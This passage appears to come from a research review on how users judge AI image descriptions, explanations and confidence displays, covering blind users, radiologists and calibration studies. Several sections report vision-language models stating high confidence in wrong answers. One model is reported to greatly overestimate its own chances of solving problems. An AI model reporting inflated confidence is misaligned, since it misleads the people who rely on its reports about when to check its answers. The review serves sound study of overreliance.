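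Participants who had only written explanations tended to agree with the AI even when the explanations were poor. This helped them when the AI's suggestion was right but poorly explained: they were 6.6 points more accurate than with a heatmap. It also suggests that the written explanations reassured participants partly just by being there.

The combination of text and heatmap worked best when the explanation's quality matched the suggestion's correctness. Participants were then 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, and the benefit held after correction for multiple comparisons. In the mismatched cases, the combined display seemed to reduce accuracy by 3.9 points, although that could be chance. A doctor can't know in advance which kind of case is on the screen. Adding a heatmap to a written explanation is therefore a sensible precaution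 against wrong answers with poor explanations, but not against wrong answers with accurate explanations.

These results may understate the problem in ordinary clinical work, where nobody asks doctors how useful an AI's explanation was. In the study, the researchers asked participants after each film how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, partly to make them engage with it.

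Kayser and colleagues credit Morrison and colleagues (2024) with the first experiment to test written explanations in this way, which had people identify birds. Morrison and colleagues classed each explanation as correct or incorrect, but did not measure how accurate the explanations were when the AI's answer was wrong. They could therefore study bad reasons for right answers, but not single out the good-looking reasons for wrong answers that did the most harm on the chest X-rays.

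Cited sources may persuade people in much the same way. Chanda and colleagues tested physicians on written dermatology questions rather than images, using a language model that supported its answers with passages from guidelines and a textbook. Physicians who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no passage supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. These subgroups are small, and because the physicians rated the support themselves, those already inclined to believe a wrong answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

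### Users who have only the description

A doctor who doubts an AI's description of an X-ray can look at the X-ray, but blind and low-vision people who ask a phone app what is in front of them must judge the answer in some other way. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) points out that heatmaps don't help them. Evidence about how they judge these answers comes mostly from interviews and small experiments. Even for users in general, few of the 43 papers that Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) surveyed in *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* studied trust through contact with actual users.

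The usual measures of overreliance work poorly here because they compare a user's final answer with a first answer given alone, and someone who cannot see a photograph often has no first answer. Believing a wrong description is overreliance if the person could have done better without the app, for example by feeling the object or calling a friend. If they had no other source of information, they were misinformed, but it is hard to say that they relied too much on the app. Researchers have therefore mostly asked how much people trust the descriptions and how many errors they notice.

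An early study found that people trusted captions even when the captions made little sense. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, watched six blind people go through 14 Twitter posts with automatic image captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned participants that some would be, and explained how the captions expressed uncertainty.

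In one post, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people might say "our best days are behind us" and that they should be proved wrong. The image showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption tentatively described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the post with the caption by imagining that the skateboarder was an old man. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted the captions and normally asked her daughter about a picture before sharing it. Yet she said she would probably have shared this one, believing it showed a skateboarder.

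The mismatch between the post and the caption was her best evidence of an error, and she explained it away. The failure on the nipple film was different, because everything the reader could see there fitted the wrong answer. Her case also shows that interviews about caution need care, because people can sincerely describe checking habits that they don't follow when faced with a particular caption.

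MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Wording that stressed the chance of error slightly lowered their trust in captions that did not fit the post. Both parts of the study are about ten years old, and current models seldom make errors as large as describing a politician as a skateboarder.

The errors that remain in a model's image descriptions can be harder to notice, because everything else in a paragraph-long description may be correct. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) give examples such as reading "6mg" as "8mg", mistaking a cleaning product for shampoo, and leaving out the warning on a medicine label. They also cite earlier research in which blind users were more likely than sighted evaluators to find such models' wrong answers plausible.

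### How many errors people catch

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) provides the best count of errors that users caught. Twelve blind and low-vision people used an object-recognition app at home on 15 groceries, including cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, jars of dill and oregano, and bags of crisps. They photographed each item, heard the app's label, and said whether they thought it was right, then went through all the items again. The app was right 76% of the time.

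On average, participants caught 49% of the app's errors. Each heard about 23 correct labels and wrongly rejected fewer than one of them on average, so their mistakes were mostly accepting wrong labels. They did no better in the second round. Because there were only 12 participants and their results varied widely, the true average share of errors caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

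Many of the missed errors were consistent with what users could feel. A can of Coca-Cola and a can of Diet Coke have the same shape and weight, so a user holding one cannot tell by touch that the app has confused the two. The user would notice if the app called the can a bag of crisps.

People probably catch fewer errors in daily life than in this test, because Hong and Kacorri asked participants to judge every label. In interviews before the test, participants described how they used their own apps, which gave 20 pairings of a person with an app. In nine of these, the person never checked the results. Some said they trusted the app, and others said errors were easy to spot. In six of the 20, the person reported never having encountered a recognition error, but people who cannot see the object may not know when the app is wrong, as one participant pointed out ("If it's wrong, I wouldn't know").

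Users who notice an error may also not blame the model for it. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that blind users often blame their own photograph when a low-stakes answer turns out to be wrong. This is reasonable, since framing a picture without seeing it is difficult, but a user who does it every time will keep underestimating how often the model is wrong and see less reason to check it. The paper also reports that people who believed a recognition system's outputs were almost as certain of the wrong ones as of the right ones.

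Users in more recent interviews were more cautious. Participants in *More Than Just Access* (2026) were somewhat sceptical of AI descriptions and found them easiest to verify when they already knew something about the subject, but the paper points out that people most need an independent judgement when they know least. Trust also varies with the task. *Say It My Way* (2026) found that participants trusted the AI more to identify things when little was at stake than to tell them where something was. They checked text reading less often than descriptions or locations, which is worrying if the text is the dose on a medicine label.

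It is hard to tell whether users have become more careful since the Twitter study, because the recent evidence comes from what people said about their habits. The woman who would have shared the skateboarder image also sounded careful in conversation.

### Checking without looking

The simplest check that does not depend on sight is to compare the description with what the user already knows. In an example from Chen and colleagues, blind users recognised that an "accordion" in a kitchen was an error, but this check misses errors that are believable.

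Some people check an answer by taking several photographs. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) took three or four from different angles and believed the answer if the app said "bottle" three times. This works well against errors caused by blur, glare and bad framing, which change between photographs, but badly when the object itself causes the error. Suppose an app mislabels a product in 20% of photographs. If the errors are independent, three photographs in a row will all be mislabelled only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of the errors come from products that the app always gets wrong, three photographs will agree on a wrong answer for at least 10% of products, and taking more photographs of those products would not help.

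An independent source of evidence is more useful. Another participant in the same interviews scanned a can's barcode and then checked whether the AI also described the can as beans. The participant already knew what was in the can from the barcode, so the check was mainly a way to decide whether to trust the AI on things without barcodes. This is an easy way to learn how good the AI is on packaged food, but it gives little evidence of how well the AI reads a letter or describes a street.

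A second app can help if it makes different mistakes. But *Misfitting With AI* (2024) found that switching apps did not always resolve the uncertainty. If one app describes a clock and another a hat, the user knows that something is wrong but not which description to believe. Participants in that study turned to sighted people for high-risk tasks that required accuracy. A sighted person can catch almost any visible error, but asking for help takes time and means giving up some privacy and independence, which may be why the person uses the app.

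Chen and colleagues built a tool that makes answers easier to compare. It collects three descriptions of the same image from each of three vision-language models, then either merges the nine descriptions or summarises where they agree and differ. A merged description might list a chair's colour as "red, pink, or magenta". In a test with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions, participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the tool as with a single description, and 14 of the 15 preferred seeing variations.

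That is a large effect, and the participants were the people the tool is meant for. But they also rated the models' responses as less reliable overall, and people who are more suspicious will catch more errors anyway. To know whether they had become better at telling right from wrong, we would also need to know how many correct claims they came to doubt. Disagreement also can't reveal errors that all the models share, such as a misprint on the packet or a label that every model misreads. Nine matching descriptions would then make the wrong answer more convincing than a single description would.

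*Beyond Being Accurate* describes another approach, ImageExplorer, which lets people explore an image in layers on a touchscreen. The paper reports that blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they used this system than when they read captions. As with the variations, users need more than scepticism.

### Scoring the explanation

A model could also check the explanation on the user's behalf. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scores for this, each from 0 to 1.

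Visual fidelity measures how much of the explanation is true of the image. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about details in the image, such as whether there is a clock on the building. A vision-language model then answers them from the image.

visual fidelity = (questions answered "yes") / (all questions asked)

Despite the name, an explanation with a high score may not be faithful, because a model that barely used the image to choose its answer could still describe the image correctly afterwards.

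Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives. The software blanks out any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, so that the word "noon" can't count as evidence for noon. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon", and a separate language model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each statement.

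contrastiveness = (support for the model's answer) / (total support for all possible answers)

In the example from He and colleagues, a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows, with the options morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The right answer is afternoon, but the model answers "noon". It explains that there is a clock on the side of the building, and that the light and shadows suggest the sun is at its highest point. The explanation sounds sensible to anyone who can't see the picture, but it leaves out what time the clock shows.

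The check confirms only half of the details, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The claim about the shadows, for instance, is false. With the answers blanked out, the explanation's support is 0.01 for morning, 0.98 for noon and 0.72 for afternoon, and dawn adds practically nothing:

contrastiveness = 0.98 / (0.01 + 0.98 + 0.72) = 0.57

Multiplying the two scores gives 0.50 × 0.57, or about 0.29. Seeing 0.29 next to the confidently worded paragraph gives a user a reason to doubt the paragraph.

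The two scores detect different mistakes. On the nipple film, the sentence about a round, well-defined density would get the maximum score for visual fidelity because it is true. Contrastiveness could reveal the problem. If the sentence supports "nodule" and "nipple shadow" equally, at 0.9 each, the score is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. But this works only if "nipple shadow" is on the list. If the only alternative were a broken rib, with support of 0.02, the score would be 0.98 and the wrong answer would look very well supported.

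He and colleagues tested the scores on people who had to decide whether a model's answers were right without seeing the images. Each condition had 30 participants, who each judged ten answers, half of them wrong. They earned ten cents for a correct judgement, lost ten for a mistake, and could say they were unsure. On a set of general-knowledge questions about everyday photographs, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised accuracy by 11.1 points and lowered the rate at which people believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

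They also rejected right answers less often, by 5.3 points, so the score did more than make them suspicious. Each score alone reduced false belief by only about 2 to 4 points. Whether the screen called the number a measure of the explanation's quality or the AI's confidence made little difference, which suggests that people responded to its size without thinking much about what it measured.

However, the participants were online workers, presumably sighted, from whom the researchers had withheld the image. Blind users differ from them in ways that could make the score more or less useful. They usually know where they took the photograph and can often touch the object, so they may already catch some of the errors the score would reveal. They also have long experience of these apps, and a mistake can affect their daily lives, whereas the participants lost only ten cents.

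The scores also worked less well on VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about pictures they took with their phones. To be useful, the scores should be higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the combined score was 0.27 higher for right answers on the general-knowledge questions, but 0.08 lower on VizWiz for answers that were right according to the answer key.

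He and colleagues mostly blame the answer key. GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" for a picture of skyscrapers that included a bank's logo, and this was marked wrong because the accepted answer was something like "tall buildings". An expert reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers that had been marked wrong but whose explanations had very high visual fidelity, and judged 12 valid. That is a fair defence, but the other eight were apparently real errors with accurate descriptions, the same misleading combination that did the most harm on the chest X-rays.

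The results also depend on which model checks the explanations. GPT-4o had checked its own, and a model may repeat its mistakes when it is given the same picture again. When Qwen2.5-VL did the checking, visual fidelity on VizWiz was 0.10 higher for GPT-4o's right answers than for its wrong ones. When Gemma-3n did it, the wrong answers scored slightly higher.

Contrastiveness has a further problem with blind users' questions, which do not come with a list of possible answers. The researchers created one by giving GPT-4o the correct answer and having it generate three believable wrong ones. An app on a blind person's phone would have to generate the list without being given the correct answer, and could easily leave that answer out.

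## Whether showing the model's confidence helps

Showing a model's confidence can help people reject its mistakes if its wrong answers come with lower confidence than its right ones. If the model reports high confidence in a wrong answer, showing that confidence can leave people worse off than showing the answer alone. Experiments with image classifiers have produced both results. Vision-language models tend to be overconfident about images, so the confidence figures they state are a poor guide to which answers need checking.

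The most familiar confidence cue is a percentage next to the answer. Medical software often gives a suspicion score, such as the score from 0 to 100 attached to each mark in the British mammography experiment. A system can also express doubt in words, such as "possibly a nodule". The automatic captions on Twitter used hedged wording of this kind. Another option is to list several possible answers, with a longer list signalling more doubt.

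### Why a score of 87 need not mean an 87% chance

A suspicion score may only rank cases. If software gives one mammogram 87 and another 60, the first is more suspicious, but developers could rescale every score without changing the order. An "85 percent match" between two faces can likewise measure their similarity rather than the chance that they belong to the same person.

Another weakness of the percentages that image classifiers produce is that they are not automatically calibrated. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) points this out about modern neural networks that use a formula called softmax. The classifier first gives each possible label a raw score. Softmax then raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the percentages add up to 100.

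The problem can be severe when an image fits none of the labels. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "cat" and "dog", and gives a photograph of a squirrel raw scores of 4 and 1 respectively. Softmax turns these into 95% and 5%. The 95% means only that the photograph matches "cat" better than "dog", because the classifier has no label for "neither".

Even a calibrated score can mislead when a hospital uses it on different patients. Suppose that half the women in a test set have cancer, and that 87% of the mammograms scoring 87 show it. That score is then about 6.7 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it (0.87/0.13). If the same holds in a screening programme where 1 woman in 200 has cancer, a score of 87 means a chance of about 3%:

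chance of cancer = (0.005 × 6.7) / (0.005 × 6.7 + 0.995) ≈ 0.03

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

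Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler measure, average confidence minus accuracy. This gives 78% − 71% = 7 points, which is lower because the model's underconfidence in the second bin cancels some of its overconfidence in the first.

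Good calibration is not enough to show a user which answers are wrong. In the next table, three invented models each get 70 of 100 answers right.

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | Does confidence identify the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | no |
| B | 60% | 50% | 0.43 | yes, all of them |
| C | 95% | 95% | 0.25 | no |

Model A's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help the user decide which answers to check first. Model B is badly calibrated, yet a user who learned how its scores relate to its errors could avoid every mistake by rejecting the answers shown with 50% confidence.

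Real classifiers are usually somewhere in between. The one Nguyen and colleagues used was right on about 73% of everyday pictures, so accepting every label would be the right decision about 73% of the time. Accepting only labels with at least 55% confidence, and rejecting the rest, was the right decision 80.8% of the time. The scores were therefore informative, but many errors still had high scores or many right answers had low ones.

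### Combining two kinds of confidence

People's confidence in their own answers also varies, and they are not always unsure about the same images as a classifier. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, collected answers from people and classifiers on 4,800 photographs, many distorted with noise. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On some pictures, all six people who answered were unsure and at most one was right, while at least four of the five classifiers were right. On others, all six people were confident and right, while most of the classifiers were wrong.

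A statistical model combined each person's answer and confidence with a classifier's. These human-classifier pairs were often more accurate than pairs of people or pairs of classifiers, because people and classifiers tended to struggle with different pictures. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) achieved a similar benefit with a simpler formula. In both cases a formula combined the judgments, but a person who sees the classifier's confidence on a screen may give it too much weight or ignore it.

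In *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), people did well at combining a classifier's answers with their own judgment. They sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", with help from a classifier that highlighted its likely answers in darker or lighter green to show its confidence. They followed it most often when they were unsure and it was confident. Their accuracy improved even when the classifier was less accurate than they were on average, which is possible if people defer to it on pictures where it is more likely to be right than they are.

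The researchers compared participants' habits with every possible rule for when to follow the classifier, based on the person's confidence and the classifier's. With the three classifiers tested, the average participant's approach beat 97%, 87% and 92% of these rules. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers) also reports no automation bias.

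However, Tejeda and colleagues told participants the right answer after every picture, so they could learn how far to trust each shade of green. A radiologist may wait years to learn whether a dismissed spot was cancer, and a blind person may never learn that a label was wrong. The pictures in the study also showed things most people recognise easily, such as bears and ovens.

### Hiding or showing confidence

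In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers tested whether the confidence display itself helps by comparing it with a plain answer. Their 135 participants first classified similar noisy photographs alone, then saw a classifier's advice and could change their answers. Some saw only the classifier's top answer, and others saw all 16 categories shaded by confidence.

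Showing the model's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. Someone who would be right 60% of the time when shown only the model's answer would be right about 63% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second. The display made no clear difference with a classifier about as accurate as people.

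Showing confidence also affected how often people switched from their first answer. It lowered the odds of switching by 30% with the best classifier and raised them by 56% with the worst, so people followed the worst classifier more. That classifier was trained only on ordinary photographs, without this kind of noise, and was the worst calibrated of the three. Showing its confidence reduced the benefit of its advice, but participants' final answers were still better on average than their first ones with every classifier and display.

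The researchers suspect that poor calibration misled people, but they could not separate its effect from that of poor accuracy. The shading also showed alternative answers that the plain display left out. The experiment with 220 physicians had a similar problem, because its boxes and comparison images changed along with the stated confidence.

Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested a nearly ideal warning in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. In each of five rounds, 130 people had 18 seconds to check 15 animal pictures labelled "cat" or "dog". Five labels were wrong, and all five had a yellow border, which meant the model's confidence was below 80%. Participants corrected an average of 4.57 of the five errors when the pictures showed cats and dogs, and 4.25 when they showed other animals, such as squirrels.

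Participants caught about 85% to 90% of the errors under time pressure. Some checked the pictures with yellow borders first, as the designers would hope, while others distrusted the model and checked everything. The model flagged all its errors for every participant, so the study can't show how many they would have caught without the borders or if some errors had had green borders. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which people performed worst with a model that was often wrong but highly confident.

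### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set is a list of every label that a model cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. The method for building one, conformal prediction, does not require calibrated percentages. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. Developers collect images with known labels that the classifier has not seen in training. Suppose they have 99.
2. For each image, they subtract the classifier's score for the true label from 1. A large result means that the classifier gave the truth little support.
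3. They choose an error rate, such as 10%, and sort the results from smallest to largest. With 99 images, the cutoff is the 90th result, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, the software lists every label for which 1 minus the score is below 0.85, which means every label scoring more than 15%.

If a classifier gave the nipple film 60% for "nodule", 25% for "nipple shadow", 10% for "rib" and 5% for "blood vessel", the list would contain "nodule" and "nipple shadow". The second label would give the reader an alternative to test. For another film with 95% for "nodule", the list would contain only that label.

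Lists built this way contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, if the new images come from the same source as the 99. The guarantee doesn't apply to each image or each kind of image, so the lists could be right far less often for a rare disease. They also can't include a label the classifier has never learned.

Cresswell and colleagues compared prediction sets with fixed lists of three labels. Participants saw a photograph of a household object for 0.22 seconds and chose among 20 labels. The prediction sets averaged 1.68 labels, and both kinds of list contained the true label about equally often. People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists or with no help. Most of the advantage came from photographs where the prediction set had only one label.

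A prediction set with only one label looks the most certain, even when that label is wrong. Participants chose a label from the set 95% of the time, close to the 94% of the time they had been told it would contain the correct one. This is encouraging, but the photographs on which they chose a label outside the set may not have been the ones where the set was wrong. For types of object that the classifier recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

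### When a longer list helps

The benefit of a longer list of possible labels depends on how well the user can pick the right one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated users, one who always recognises the right label when it is listed and one who picks from the list at random. If a three-label list contains the right label 90% of the time and a ten-label list 98%, the longer list raises the first user's accuracy from 90% to 98% but lowers the second's from 30% to 9.8%.

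Most people are between these extremes. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the list. This rule stops people from rejecting a list that contains the correct label, but it also prevents them from answering correctly when the list omits it.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no predictions, the classifier's top answer with its percentage, its top ten with percentages, or a prediction set without percentages. On difficult but undistorted photographs, people with prediction sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels, and 52.8% when they averaged about 52. The larger sets came with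 images that were harder for the classifier, so size may not explain the whole drop. But when people with prediction sets got difficult pictures wrong, the right label had often been in the set.

The researchers also distorted some photographs with heavy blur, snow or frost, which the classifier had not met in training. When its top answer was still right, people did best with that answer and its percentage (89.6%) and worst with prediction sets (79.5%). On the difficult distorted photographs, the order changed:

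| Display | Accuracy where the sets averaged 30 labels | Accuracy where the sets averaged 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with percentage | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten with percentages | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The model's top answer was wrong on all ten photographs in the first group and nine of the ten in the second. In these two groups, people who saw that answer with its percentage did worse than people who saw no predictions. This is the clearest evidence here that a confidence figure may not protect people from wrong answers about unfamiliar images. The average across all the photographs hides this effect, because overall accuracy rose from 41% with no predictions to 63% with the top answer and its percentage.

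Prediction sets did better because they grew long enough to include the correct label for 90% of these difficult photographs. On the second group, people did just as well without a list. These distortions also happened to suit the method. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* explains that researchers usually take longer lists as a sign that the image is ambiguous, not that the model lacks knowledge. A classifier that confidently mistakes a squirrel for a cat could still produce a list with one label.

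### Confidence that vision-language models state

A vision-language model can include its confidence in its reply, for example "90% sure". Developers can also calculate a confidence figure from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that these two figures often disagree, and that models frequently gave wrong answers a confidence of 95% or more. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, calibration error stayed above 20 percentage points however the researchers worded the request. Some wordings improved accuracy without improving calibration.

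Results are similar for medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of openly available models (InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL) on three sets of questions about medical images. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model, and larger models were no better calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a correction that used a second model as an expert assessor reduced calibration error on medical questions by 40% on average, which would bring an error of 20 points down to 12. But a correction can reduce calibration error just by lowering every confidence figure, which would not help anyone find the wrong answers.

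One proposal is to ask the model for two figures. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to rate its description of the image separately from its reasoning about it, then combines the ratings with a harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2 × seeing × reasoning / (seeing + reasoning)

With 0.3 for seeing and 0.9 for reasoning, the formula gives 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6. The formula is sensible because good reasoning about a misread image is of little use. For the nipple film, the model would need to give its reasoning a low score, because it could describe the round spot correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

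There is only weak evidence that a model's confidence figures respond to what it wrote about the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the description and reasoning that came before the figures. With one Qwen3-VL model, confidence in what it saw hardly changed in about 64% to 73% of comparisons. With a version trained by the VL-Calibration method, the range was 70% to 79%. Some stability is reasonable if the changes don't matter to the answer, but users can't rely on a figure to spot a bad description if it barely responds when the description changes.

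These results come from openly available models and may not apply to the strongest commercial ones. In text tasks, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but confidence changed too little as questions got harder. The models also tended to report round numbers. Non-reasoning chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their confidence reports, compared with 61.1% for models that reason at length before answering.

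At least one recent commercial model is still overconfident, though it was tested on mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3%. Selecting problems by the model's own estimates favours those whose chances it overestimated, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

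Few studies have directly tested how people respond to a vision-language model's stated confidence about images. The nearest evidence comes from He and colleagues, whose participants responded to a number in much the same way whether the screen labelled it as confidence or as explanation quality. If users treat a model's stated confidence the same way, they will probably accept a wrong answer too readily when it is shown with 95% confidence.

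### When the display is worth having

A misleading confidence figure does harm by leading users to skip worthwhile checks. In the earlier worked example, checking was worthwhile only if the chance of error was above 4%, so a user who sees 98% confidence, which implies a 2% chance of error, skips the check. If answers at 98% are actually wrong 10% of the time, checking would have had an expected benefit of 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 at a cost of 4, so the user loses an expected net benefit of 6 per image.

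The evidence supports showing confidence when developers have tested a classifier on the kind of images its users have and found that its errors mostly get low scores. The results with the best noisy-photograph classifier and with short prediction sets fit this condition. For vision-language models, the evidence suggests that showing confidence is more likely to do harm, especially on hard questions, because many wrong answers come with confidence close to 100%. Even an ordinary classifier's confidence can mislead on unfamiliar images, as it did with the distorted photographs.

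Low confidence can also lead people to reject right answers. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, analysed decisions about loans and job applicants in which the AI's recommendation was right. High confidence nearly tripled the odds that people also decided correctly. With one type of explanation, people followed about 73% of the right recommendations at high confidence but only about half at low confidence. Some of the low-confidence cases may have been harder, but a yellow border on the early cancer in the 62-year-old smoker's X-ray could have given a doubtful reader another reason to dismiss it.

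## Errors that look right

Someone reading a chest X-ray may not notice that software has mistaken a nipple shadow for a nodule. If a colleague later points out the mistake, the reader may forgive it because many people would have made it, and may trust the software just as much on the next film. A plausible error can therefore be hard to detect and easy to forgive, but these are separate effects that need different experiments. Researchers measure detection by counting how many wrong answers people reject. They measure forgiveness by making sure people know about an error, then recording how much their trust in the system, or their use of it, declines.

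Users also keep trusting the software after errors they don't notice. In the earlier worked example, 5% of answers were wrong and a check revealed half of the errors, which made checking just worth its cost of 4. A user who checks every image and counts the errors they find will estimate the error rate at only 2.5%. At that rate, the benefit of checking seems to be 0.025 × 0.5 × 200 = 2.5, which is less than the cost, so the user stops checking. If the errors were less plausible and a check revealed 90% of them, the user would estimate the error rate at 4.5% and the benefit at 8.1, and would keep checking.

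### Forgiving a known error

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments, with 33 participants each, on how forgiving people are of AI errors. Participants watched sequences of ten pictures taken near railway tracks, in which an AI had supposedly marked every person in red, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Müller had placed the marks by hand. Each original picture appeared next to the marked one, so participants could see the errors.

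The first experiment compared misses of clearly visible people with misses of people who were harder to see than others in the same scene, because they were small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture.

| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Marked everyone | 95.0 |
| Missed people who were hard to see | 66.2 |
| Missed people who were easy to see | 53.9 |

Participants rated the AI 28.8 points lower when it missed people who were hard to see, and another 12.3 points lower when the missed people were easy to see. They forgave plausible misses more readily, but whether the AI had missed anyone at all affected ratings more than twice as much as how visible the missed people were. Even when the missed people were barely visible, the average rating was only about 70.

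Danger had the largest effect on the rating. The rating fell to 36.3 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the track close to the train, but was 81.9 when it missed a hard-to-see person far away and off the track. Participants marked the AI down for missing people in danger even though the instructions had said it could only detect people, not judge risk.

Müller points out that differences in danger may also explain part of the 12-point difference. People who are hard to see are often far away, which gives the train more time to brake, so it would be reasonable to rate those misses less harshly. The order of the pictures may also have contributed, according to Müller, because people tended to look tiny at the start of a sequence and larger later on. When the AI missed a tiny figure, it seemed only to need more time. When it missed a large one, it had often stopped marking someone it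 had marked earlier, which looks odd in itself.

The difference was also smaller when participants rated the ten pictures one at a time. The averages were then 74.5 and 69.0, partly because they included pictures in which the AI had missed nobody. Only the first experiment included both kinds of miss, so the other two could not confirm the difference.

Some people who work with machine learning express a similar tolerance. For *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed 15 students and engineers who had reviewed the labels that three classifiers gave to small photographs. Five of them thought better of a classifier if its wrong labels at least made sense. One said that mistaking a cat for a dog was better than mistaking it for an airplane. The participants were giving opinions about errors they had noticed, and the interviews did not measure whether they would rely on one classifier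 more than another.

Heuer and Breiter suggest that developers could use the kinds of errors a model makes to signal how accurate it is. One of their ideas is to train a model to make implausible errors rather than plausible ones. Users would think somewhat less of the model but would detect its errors more easily, since anyone who looks at the picture can see that a cat is not an airplane. But an implausible error can do more harm if nobody notices it, and a blind user could not check it against the picture.

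An error can also reduce trust more when its consequences are serious. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to act as military operators or social media moderators and view 14 images with an AI's classifications. Most participants saw one false alarm, in which the AI flagged something harmless as dangerous, and the rest saw no errors. Trust averaged 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last.

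The differences between individual groups were significant only in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who saw no errors, the extra damage from a severe error at the end could have been due to chance. Severity also differs from plausibility, because an understandable mistake can still be serious. But several participants who saw an early error said that the correct answers afterwards had restored their confidence, so a trust survey taken straight after a bad mistake may overstate how long users will distrust the software.

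### When people have to pay for the tool

The strongest evidence against the forgiveness effect comes from an experiment in which AI drew diagrams rather than interpreting images. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. If people forgive plausible errors more, failures on the simplest diagrams should have reduced reliance more.

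Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. The software drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

The number of errors clearly affected how much people bid. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams had little or no effect. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

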